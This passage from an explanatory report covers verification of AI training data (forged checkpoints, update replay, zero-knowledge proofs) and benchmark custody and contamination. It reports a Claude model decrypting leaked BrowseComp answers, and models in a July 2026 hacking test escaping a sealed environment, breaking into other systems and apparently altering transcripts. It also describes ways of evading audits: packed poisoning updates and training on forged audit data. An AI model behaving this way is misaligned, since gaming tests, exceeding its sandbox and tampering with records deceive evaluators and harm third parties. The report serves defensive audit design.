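### Checkpoints, retraining and forged records

The idea of keeping evidence from a training run came from work on model ownership. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which a developer shows that it owns a model by producing checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. A verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the first on the reported data, and checks whether the result is close to the second.

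By 2022 other researchers had found ways to forge these records. A forger can claim a "random" starting point that is already close to the finished model. A forger can also craft training examples, or reorder real ones, so that each update moves the parameters in a chosen direction. One group used forged records of small networks to support false claims about what data the networks were trained on.

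Choi and colleagues responded by making the random seed depend on the data:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses to run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing a comma in one document changes the seed, which completely changes both. A forger therefore doesn't know what the parameters will be when the model reaches each example, and so can't craft examples to push them in a chosen direction.

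The verifier also measures memorisation. A model usually predicts a text better just after training on it, and Choi and colleagues found that the effect peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. They define it as

memorisation of a text = average loss on held-out texts − loss on this text

The verifier can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the model supposedly saw the text, whereas an outsider attempting membership inference usually has only the finished model. If memorisation of the text doesn't jump between the two checkpoints, the developer probably invented at least one of them.

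The same measure can reveal skipped data. Suppose the verifier looks at the jumps for held-out texts and marks off the lowest tenth. Any texts that the developer skipped should behave like held-out texts, so about a tenth of them should fall in this range. If only 1 per cent of the reported texts fall there, the developer skipped at most about

0.01 / 0.10 = 10 per cent

Choi and colleagues tried these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments, saving a checkpoint after each. The memorisation tests exposed a record that joined two separate training runs and another that filled the gap between runs with invented checkpoints. They also distinguished honest segments from ones where the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data. When run on 1 per cent of the data, the new tests used about 1.3 per cent as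 much compute as the original training.

Added data was harder to find, because the verifier can't measure how well a model has memorised a text the verifier doesn't know about. When the researchers added data to single segments, the parameters moved further than usual in those segments, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. But the smallest addition was 5 per cent of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small backdoors or copyright violations.

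Their protocol also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and parameters. They suggest doing the checks on a secure computer cluster that both sides trust.

Research on forged records has continued. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes checking training through its gradients, cites a 2025 paper on how secure these records are as proof of ownership. *Training Witnesses* (2026) evaluated the memorisation test by Choi and colleagues and confirmed the gap they had described, finding that the test could not reliably detect added data.

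### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update instead of saving a checkpoint every thousand. The developer's machines produce the record during training, and the verifier checks it afterwards without repeating the run. Each update goes as follows:

1. Before the update, the software records a short sketch of the parameters, two hashes of the batch, and a hash of the optimiser state. The optimiser state is a set of running averages that many training methods carry from one update to the next.
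2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new parameters and a hash of the new optimiser state. These have to match the values at the start of the next update, so that nobody can swap in a different model between the two.
3. It computes an unpredictable number from everything it has just recorded. If the number falls below a set threshold, it replays the update. The developer has already committed to the result by this point, so it can't cheat only on the updates that will escape a replay.
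4. To replay an update, it restores the earlier parameters and optimiser state, runs the declared calculation again on the same batch, and compares the results. It also checks one randomly chosen parameter exactly.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one. Each signing key works only once, and the software derives the next key from it.

The sketch makes this fast enough to do at every update. Suppose one row of a model's parameters holds 2,000 numbers. The software combines them in 20 fixed ways and hashes the 20 results. Some changes to the row leave all 20 results the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change alters at least 21 of the 2,000 numbers. A cheat therefore can't avoid detection by editing only a few parameters in each row.

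One of the two batch hashes covers every run of a set number of tokens, so a verifier with a passage of at least that length can search the record for it. The match has to be exact, as with other hashes. Liu and Sharma offer exclusion claims only when the verifier can see the training data. If the verifier has only the finished model, they offer protection only against undeclared additions, such as test questions.

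The software also limits the size of the program that calculates each update. Without a limit, a developer could hide its secret data inside the program and declare an innocent dataset.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a small fraction of a full training run. In separate tests, they replaced, added or removed training sequences, and the system detected the changes almost every time when there were enough to count as meaningful poisoning.

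In another test, a 100-million-parameter model was trained honestly and then altered in ways designed to escape the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model reported, because rounding errors on real hardware make it hard to hide a change completely.

The weakest part of the design is the program that signs the records, since it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code to hide the keys and make it hard to modify. They assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. Their only evidence for this is an informal test in which an AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed. They did not do a full professional security audit. A company with skilled engineers, months to work and a strong reason to cheat would be a much harder test.

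### How many false updates escape

Suppose the software replays each update with probability 0.01. A false update, in which the developer trained on something other than the declared batch, escapes with probability 0.99. If the software chooses each replay independently, *k* false updates all escape with probability

0.99^*k*

| False updates | Chance that all of them escape |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% |
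| 25 | 78% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 459 | 1% |

The chance of catching a developer depends on how many updates it cheats on, regardless of the total number in the run. A developer will almost certainly be caught if it cheats throughout a long run and escape detection if it cheats only once.

These figures assume that a replay always exposes a false update, but the general bound that Liu and Sharma prove is much weaker. For each false update, it is

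chance of escape ≤ 1 − 0.01 × *g* / *N*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *g* is the smallest number that a change invisible to the sketch could alter. With *g* = 21 and *N* = 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of detection is about one in ten billion. A developer would have to make some 44 billion false updates before this bound on the chance of escape fell to 1 per cent.

The two calculations describe different ways of cheating. Ordinary training on secret data with AdamW, a common training method, changes the optimiser state as well as the parameters. A replay compares the whole optimiser state, so the 0.99^*k* figure applies. The weak bound applies to a developer that edits the parameters directly, leaves the optimiser state exactly as the declared update would have left it, and chooses an edit that the sketch can't detect. The replay can then catch the edit only if the developer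 changed the one parameter that the replay checks exactly. If the edit altered half the parameters, the chance of detection would be 0.5 per cent per update. It isn't known how few parameters a useful edit would need to change.

A simpler way to cheat is to pack all the poisoned documents into one update. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents came to 420,000 tokens, and each update in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used 491,520, so all the poison would fit into one update of that size. A developer or dishonest employee who spread the documents over 250 updates would have an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection, compared with 99 per cent if they put them all in one. Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly through training, so their high detection rates don't apply to packed attacks.

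The packed version may not work as an attack. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random, and a model might lose a backdoor that appeared in only one update. Similarly, a thousand test questions of 200 tokens each would take up less than half of one update, but the model might need to train on them several times to retain the answers. Even ten such updates would escape detection 90 per cent of the time.

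Replaying more updates helps, but the computation required rises quickly. For a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of 25 false updates, the software would have to replay about 17 per cent of the run. If there were only one false update, it would have to replay 99 per cent. A verifier could also ask for replays of updates that look odd, such as those that moved the parameters unusually far, as Choi and colleagues do with segments. But they warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments can escape that check too.

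None of this catches poison that was already in the declared dataset, because every replay would still match.

### Proving a step without showing the data

With replay, the verifier must still trust whoever runs it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data, can remove most of the need for that trust. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training, which prove that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the dataset. A newspaper could then check a claim about a company's training data while the company keeps both the data and the model secret.

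To make such a proof, the developer publishes commitments to the data and the parameters. It then writes the training step as a very large set of equations and proves it knows values that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains two techniques that make this possible for neural networks.

The first, called sumcheck, checks the multiplication of large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the computation. Each entry in the result is a long sum. The verifier can check a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) in 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer must answer with a small formula consistent with its earlier answers. A developer that lied about the total would have to guess the random numbers in advance to stay consistent, so it would almost certainly fail.

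The second technique, called lookup, covers functions that are awkward to write as equations. The developer commits to a table of all valid input-output pairs, then proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

Making a proof is usually much slower than checking one. AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic with fractions, but proofs need exact arithmetic with whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on a processor with 80 gigabytes only because the software handles one layer of the model at a time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training is long, often random, and carries its state from each step to the next, which makes it harder to prove than a single answer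 from a finished model.

The largest models with proofs of their training steps use low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original model and trains only a small addition to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the developer might train two thin tables with a total of 65,536 parameters, or 0.4 per cent of the original 16.8 million.

VeriLoRA, a system by Liao and colleagues, proves one such step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre processor, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself by their estimate. Xia and colleagues ran the public code on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that the proof took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step, depending on the length of the text. At 249 seconds a step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one processor. Several processors could share the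 work, but the total processor time would be the same.

### From a proven step to a proven dataset

A proof that a training step was calculated correctly is useful for custody only if it also identifies the data. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, include the custody details in the commitment. Each training example becomes one leaf of a Merkle tree:

leaf = H( input ‖ answer ‖ source, licence and processing details )

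The developer publishes the root before training, along with a hash of the original model and the training settings. It draws batches from the tree, either using a public seed that lets the verifier work out which examples come next, or in secret with a proof that each example belongs to the tree. For each training step, it proves that it used those examples and updated the model as declared. It then combines all the step proofs into one.

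The developer can also prove that it kept to a quota, such as taking no more than a fifth of the examples from one publisher. Akgül and colleagues report that proving takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and that the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The time per step is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's because, as Xia and colleagues note, the size of the model is not reported. The approximations that make the proofs practical also worsened the models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent.

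If every fine-tuning step has a proof, the developer can't secretly add examples, because the chain of proofs would no longer lead to the released model. The proofs can therefore show that particular data wasn't used in fine-tuning, but they don't cover earlier training. The chain starts from an existing model, and the proofs would still be valid if that model had already learned the test questions or the pirated novel.

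The proof also doesn't check the licence somebody entered in each leaf, so it would be just as valid for a dataset wrongly labelled "Apache 2.0".

Two other systems avoid proving every step. In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) link a model's answers to datasets that an authority has signed, and report making a proof in under a second. A hospital could use this to show patients that a medical model had learned from approved records. They describe the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the approved data. A model that also trained on unapproved records could still meet this guarantee, so it shows only that the approved data was included.

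*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on texts chosen by an auditor. The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, according to Xia and colleagues' summary. The proof shows that the model performs as if it had been trained properly, but it doesn't establish which data was used, because two different datasets could produce the same score.

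A full proof of training can be useful long after the run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and model and proves once that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later ask the developer to calculate something about the data or model and prove the answer. If a court wanted to know how many texts came from a certain publisher, the developer could prove the number without handing over the texts.

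### Could it work for the largest models?

Proving every step of a leading model's training is far from feasible at these costs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the obstacle is the usual method, and that developers should commit to everything and prove only samples.

In their design, the developer commits to its dataset, starting parameters and training procedure in advance. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step. An auditor then picks a step and some random entries, and the developer gives a zero-knowledge proof that those entries are correct. With 4,605 entries, the auditor would miss an error affecting 1 per cent of them with probability

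0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The proof would also cover the approximate arithmetic that the chips really performed, rather than a whole-number imitation of it.

A developer could still invent a complete and consistent set of results for a training run that never happened. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor install a device that hashes the traffic on the cables between the developer's machines. The developer then has to account for that traffic as well as its own records.

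They estimate this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that pays for making the calculations exactly repeatable. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs at this scale put the overhead at about 500,000 times. The new figures were not measured on a working system, and the researchers think a deployable prototype would take about three years. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is proving backpropagation (the calculation of how each parameter should change) at a meaningful scale. By November, Xia and colleagues were citing the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

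The packing problem remains even if all of this works. The 4,605 entries make it very hard to hide a large error in a step that the auditor picks, but a developer that cheats in one step out of a million could go undetected if the auditor picks other steps.

Trusted execution environments are another option. Xia and colleagues describe a system by Jin and colleagues that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats randomly chosen parts of the work inside trusted hardware. It added 11 to 36 per cent to training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes of results per 2,048 training examples. *AViD Workshop 2026* cautions that current trusted hardware gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and typically isn't practical for the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory.

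| | Replay of random updates | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | An obfuscated program on the developer's machines | The chip maker, its keys and the physical security of the machines | The cryptography, and the software that turns training into equations |
| Cost | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, with 1% of updates replayed | 11 to 36% more training time | 122 to 249 seconds for each fine-tuning step |
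| Largest model shown | 2 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 13 billion parameters, low-rank fine-tuning only |
| What the developer can claim | It used the declared data, apart from perhaps a few updates | The stated code ran on the stated data, in the parts the hardware checked | Every step with a proof used the committed data |
| Source of the figures | Liu and Sharma | Xia and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |

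Replay is the only one of these methods that anyone has shown to be affordable for training from scratch, so it is the practical choice for a developer that wants to publish believable evidence about a small or medium-sized model now. Governments that don't trust each other would need more than an obfuscated program on one side's machines. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively favors rerunning random samples of the work on computers with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

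### When the data doesn't exist yet

All these methods are easiest to use when the developer can finish the dataset before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model creates much of its own data during training. It might write 16 answers to a maths problem, which a program scores. The next update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model writes the answers to the next problem, so nobody can hash them before training starts.

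This makes the seed in Choi and colleagues' protocol unworkable, because the seed depends on every item in the dataset, and they say that the protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. They allow for datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each, as long as each dataset is large. A developer that generated answers in large rounds could perhaps adapt this method, but Choi and colleagues didn't test that. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning out of their design for now, although they acknowledge that leading models increasingly rely on it.

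Fine-tuning on people's preferences is easier to prove when the developer has collected pairs of better and worse answers beforehand, because the developer can commit to the pairs like any other dataset. Akgül and colleagues suggest extending their proofs to this case.

Liu and Sharma's system hashes each batch when the model uses it, so it doesn't need the data in advance. But a replay starts from the finished batch. It can confirm that the developer updated the model correctly on 16 answers and their scores, but not that the model wrote the answers or that the scoring program gave those scores. A developer could insert the official solution to a test question, record it as the model's own work and give it full marks, and every replay would pass. A verifier who searched the record for the solution would find it only if the developer had copied it word for word.

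To close this gap, the record would also need to include each question, the version of the model that answered it, the random seed and the scoring program's code. The software could then regenerate and rescore the answers as well as repeat the update, though each replay would take more computation. It couldn't repeat scoring done by people.

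## Custody of benchmark and other evaluation data

A thousand auditors can read a training text without harming it, but one leak can ruin a test question. Test data therefore need the opposite handling from training data. Their custodian has to keep each question secret until the test, list everyone who sees it, and set a date after which it counts as exposed. For one maths problem, the list might look like this:

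| Date | Who saw it | What they saw | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The author | Question and solution | Wrote it |
| 20 February | Two reviewers | Question and solution | Checked it |
| 9 June | Company A | Question | Received it when an evaluator tested a model on company A's servers |
| 1 September | Everyone | Question and solution | The custodian published it |

The question counts as exposed to company A from 9 June and to everyone else from 1 September. If companies A and B both release models in August that solve it, B's result is better evidence of its model's ability. The list separates questions from solutions because a company that has only the question must solve it before training on the answer.

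The list gives an investigator a few people to ask, but it won't include anyone who saw the data indirectly, such as a friend to whom a reviewer sent a photograph of the screen.

### How questions get out

Benchmark data leaks most simply through publication. Benchmark makers often post questions and answers online so that anyone can run the test, and crawlers then collect them. Encrypting the answers doesn't help if the key is public too. The Decoder reports that a Claude model taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, found the encrypted answers and the key online and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's software flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. The model still got eight of them right after Anthropic blocked the leaks, and Anthropic lowered its best score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

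Authors and reviewers can also leak questions. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had more than 60 contributors. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss problems by email or work on them in the online editors Overleaf and Colab.

Testing a model can expose benchmark questions even if no one leaks them. When an evaluator uses a company's web service, every question goes to the company's servers. The company may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check. If the model's parameters are public, the evaluator can run it elsewhere. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers for data security. Those servers failed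 so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which made the score less precise.

Epoch AI had no such option for models with private parameters. *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a round of tests on the benchmark's hardest problems in which Epoch staff used the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI. The questions Epoch was withholding from OpenAI therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, though their solutions did not.

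### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Press coverage said that the problems had been kept unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3, with a score of about 25 per cent on the benchmark. On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper included an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

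The LessWrong post drew attention to this the following month. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying for their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that not negotiating harder had been a mistake. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to much of the data, under a verbal agreement not to train on it.

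Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for those. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

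When OpenAI announced its score, there was no finished holdout set to check it against. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he personally believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before an independent test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the holdout would include problems that people at OpenAI had seen. He was right that this weakened the holdout, because a company with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them or write similar ones for practice.

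No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone would check the verbal agreement not to train on them, and putting it in writing wouldn't have answered that question. Another commenter pointed out that researchers could keep the agreement and still use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. A proof of training data wouldn't reveal this, because no training update would have used a test question. The access list therefore needs to record each time a developer runs the test and why, as well as who has read it.

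The later Tier 4 results are mildly reassuring. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch held back the questions and solutions of the other 20. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the held-back set. That is 25 per cent of the held-back problems and 11 per cent of those OpenAI had. If OpenAI had trained on its share, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But eight solved problems are too few to show whether it did, and they are not evidence about o3.

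Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also changed the terms for a later benchmark of unsolved research problems. Its *FrontierMath* announcement names a different funder, Schmidt Sciences, and offers the programs that check solutions to anyone for a fee, with no exclusive access. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the original benchmark after the June 2026 update, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

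### Withdrawing SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI publicly released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a set of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real bug in one of 12 open-source projects. The model has to fix the bug, and hidden tests check the fix. The human programmers' original fixes are on the web, in the same places where AI developers collect code for training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced on 23 February that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, a second model checked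 the strongest cases for such leaks.

OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), such as tests that rejected correct fixes. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. The flaws increased the advantage of contamination, because a model that had seen the original fix could supply the name, while a model that was better at programming but hadn't seen the fix would fail.

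OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

After these reversals, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) called for every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with audit results, the unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. If SWE-bench Verified had had such a trail, a buyer could have seen how much of a model's score came from the disputed tasks.

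### Leaks that secrecy can't stop

Keeping the questions secret wouldn't have been enough. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the precaution that each one gets past. They use "contamination" more broadly than usual, to cover five cases:

- Direct: the training data contain the question itself, in any wording or language.
- Derivative: the training data contain the material behind the question. A hospital might keep a medical test private but base it on published case reports that the model has read.
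- Temporal: the model learned how events turned out. A question that asks for a forecast then tests only memory.
- Distributional: the question is new, but it follows such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Changing the names or numbers may then lower the score.
- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, perhaps on the web or in files left on the test machine.

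Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. Custody records can help with two of the other kinds. If the records list the sources behind each question, a developer can search its training data for them. If they give the date each answer became known, an evaluator can compare it with the model's training cutoff. Detecting distributional contamination requires an experiment, such as scoring the model on altered versions of the same questions.

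### Marker strings and overlap searches

Benchmark makers can put a marker string, called a canary, in every test file so that honest developers can filter out any page that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it probably trained on a page containing it, though that page could have been an article about the benchmark rather than a test file.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, puts the same 28-character string in its public files and on every item of its private set. Its software looks first for exact copies, then for near-copies, using

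similarity = 1 − number of single-character edits / length of the longer text

One wrong character in a 28-character string gives a similarity of about 0.96. If a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the private set has probably leaked. However, it is hard to establish that a developer that crawls the web never had access to those files. A separate string for the private set would remove this ambiguity, and a different string for each recipient would help identify who leaked it.

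Marker strings work only if people use them and leave them in place. A student who retypes a question on a forum will omit the string, and a dishonest developer can delete it and train on the question. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the widely used benchmarks ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no marker.

An overlap search looks for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. It finds copied questions even if they carry no marker, but misses rephrased ones. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of test questions. The rephrased questions passed the overlap filters, and the model's scores rose to the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model.

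Searching the training data for test questions also creates a custody problem. Someone has to bring the two together, and a tester who sends the questions to the developer has exposed them.

Outsiders without the training data can use membership inference to estimate whether a model was trained on a benchmark question, but this works poorly when the model has seen the question only once or twice. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that examines a model's internal activity and scored 54.0 and 51.9 in those cases, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

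### Parallel tests and sealed servers

A parallel test consists of new questions that match an older set in subject and difficulty. If a model scores 90 per cent on the old questions and 78 per cent on the new ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones. Researchers wrote GSM1k, for example, to match an existing set of school maths problems. But a set written years later might be harder by accident, which would produce the same gap.

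*Excess Separability* recommends preparing the twin when the benchmark is new, by setting aside a random part of the questions. Random selection means that the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, and the likely size of that difference can be estimated. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 80 per cent, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to five points. The twin also shares the original's weaknesses. If both halves are based on the same published case reports, derivative contamination will raise both scores and leave no gap.

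A sealed test server holds the questions and runs the model without an internet connection. This keeps the questions from the developer and stops the model from looking up answers online, but the developer has to hand over the model. Files on the server can also contain answers. In programming tasks, for example, the project's version history may include the fix the model is being asked to write.

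Capable models can escape a sealed test environment. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a test of hacking ability did so and broke into other organisations' systems. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed the safety settings. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, but the investigators found altered transcripts. An evaluator therefore needs a log from outside the sealed environment, such as a record of network traffic, as well as the transcript from inside it.

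### Proving that a text is absent

A sorted Merkle tree lets a tester ask about a secret question without sending it to the developer. Suppose a training set has four texts, and the developer sorts their hashes before building the tree:

```
position 1    1c...
position 2    4e...
position 3    9b...
position 4    d7...
```

The tester hashes the question, gets `73...`, and sends only that value. The developer replies with the entries at positions 2 and 3 and a Merkle proof for each. The proofs show that the two entries are neighbours under the published root. Since `73...` would fall between them, the question isn't in the tree.

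The developer could cheat by putting `73...` after `d7...`, where the proof would miss it. An auditor can rule this out by reading the whole list of hashes in order and recomputing the root, without seeing any of the texts. The random string that hides easily guessed contents in a commitment prevents the tester from working out where a text's hash belongs. A keyed function like the one in Valsorda's directory of encryption keys could replace the random string.

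A benchmark question is also likely to appear in the middle of a longer page, and the page's hash won't match the question's. The developer could instead hash every run of, say, 13 words. A page of 1,000 words has 988 such runs, so a billion pages would need nearly a trillion hashes, or about 32 terabytes. Each Merkle proof would grow from about 30 hashes to only about 40.

Checking training data for a test question's exact wording will not catch a paraphrase or translation. If the question is "What is the smallest prime number greater than 100?", the training data might contain "Find the first prime after 100" and the same question in French, both with the answer. The developer could still truthfully prove that the original wording is absent. Software can score how close two texts are in meaning, but somebody has to choose a cutoff, and a low one would flag ordinary maths lessons.

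The proof also covers only the committed dataset, so the tester needs a proof of training data as well.

### Passing an audit with forged training data

A developer that knows the test can cheat on it even when every proof about its training is valid. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy without revealing the model.

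Their main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. Suppose it gets hold of the 1,000 claims that the auditor will use. It puts them in its training data with the correct decisions. Around each one it adds near-copies, such as the same claim with a repair bill one penny higher or lower, and labels them all "deny". With 50 numbers in each claim, this makes

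1,000 × 50 × 2 = 100,000 near-copies

The insurer then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree learns to decide the auditor's claims correctly and to deny almost everything else. The insurer has followed the declared training procedure on the committed data, so a proof of training would pass. A proof that the model is accurate on the auditor's claims would also pass.

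Luck and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on six public datasets, using decision trees and audit sets of up to 1,000 records. In one attack, a model scored over 99 per cent in the audit and under 30 per cent on fresh records from the same source. The attack had some effect even when the attacker knew only a small part of the audit set. The researchers also added extra copies of the audit records to the training data, so that common statistical tests could not tell the two datasets apart. In the fairness version, a model treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards.

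Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described, and the other three left out details that would settle the question but suggested using public datasets for the audit, which would make them vulnerable. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. However, the schemes only prove how a model performs on one dataset, and an auditor wants to know how it will perform on new data.

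Most of the evidence for the attack comes from decision trees, which can learn an exception for a single record. Preliminary experiments suggest that variations of it also work on neural networks. Nobody has shown the attack on a large language model, though a model that has memorised a public benchmark produces a cruder version of the same result.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

The remedy is to make the developer commit to its model before anyone chooses the test. Luck and colleagues prove that this order works for any property that an auditor can estimate well from a random sample, provided that the sample comes from the same source as the cases the model will later face. Adding the access list and an exposure date gives a protocol with six steps:

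1. Commit. The developer publishes commitments to the model, its training data, and the software and settings for the test. The auditor publishes a Merkle root for a large pool of secret questions, so that neither side can change anything later.
2. Draw. A public lottery picks questions from the pool, as in a spot check of training data, so the auditor can neither favour the developer nor pick on it.
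3. Reveal. The auditor releases the chosen questions, to a sealed server if possible. If they have to go to the developer's own servers, the auditor enters that date in the access list.
4. Run. The developer proves that the answers come from the committed model, for example with a zero-knowledge proof. For a large language model this may cost too much, and a sealed server that checks the model's hash is more practical.
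5. Log. The auditor keeps the transcripts, the network records and any failed attempts, and publishes the settings with the score. Epoch's public changelog shows why settings matter, since in November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens to work with and started a new version number.
6. Retire. The auditor marks the questions as exposed and publishes them with their answers. Nobody uses them again for a score that has to be trustworthy.

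Angulo and colleagues designed a form for the logging step. It covers the groups of questions tested, the effort allowed, the precautions against each kind of contamination, and whether anyone rewrote the questions. "Unknown" is a valid answer, which is sensible because an evaluator often can't tell what a private model trained on. They had two people check 41 model reports and research papers. Only 13 per cent reported the effort allowed, and none addressed all five kinds of contamination. The two checkers often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

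How many questions the auditor needs depends on how precise the verdict has to be. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 per cent and allows a margin δ of 2 percentage points. The model passes if it gets at most 7 per cent of *n* fresh questions wrong. Luck and colleagues show that the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above 9 per cent is at most

2e^(−2*n*δ²)

and the chance of failing a model that meets the 5 per cent target has the same limit. With 10,000 questions, that is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. Halving the margin to 1 point takes 40,000 questions. With 50 questions, the size of FrontierMath's planned holdout, an equally strong guarantee would need a margin of about 28 points.

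### What fresh questions cost

An insurer's auditor can draw 10,000 recent claims from existing files, but writing test questions is far more expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post quoted Epoch job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 per FrontierMath problem. At those rates, 10,000 problems would cost $3 million to $10 million, and the auditor would have to retire them after one use. School-level questions would cost less, and a smaller sample is enough to detect a large difference between models.

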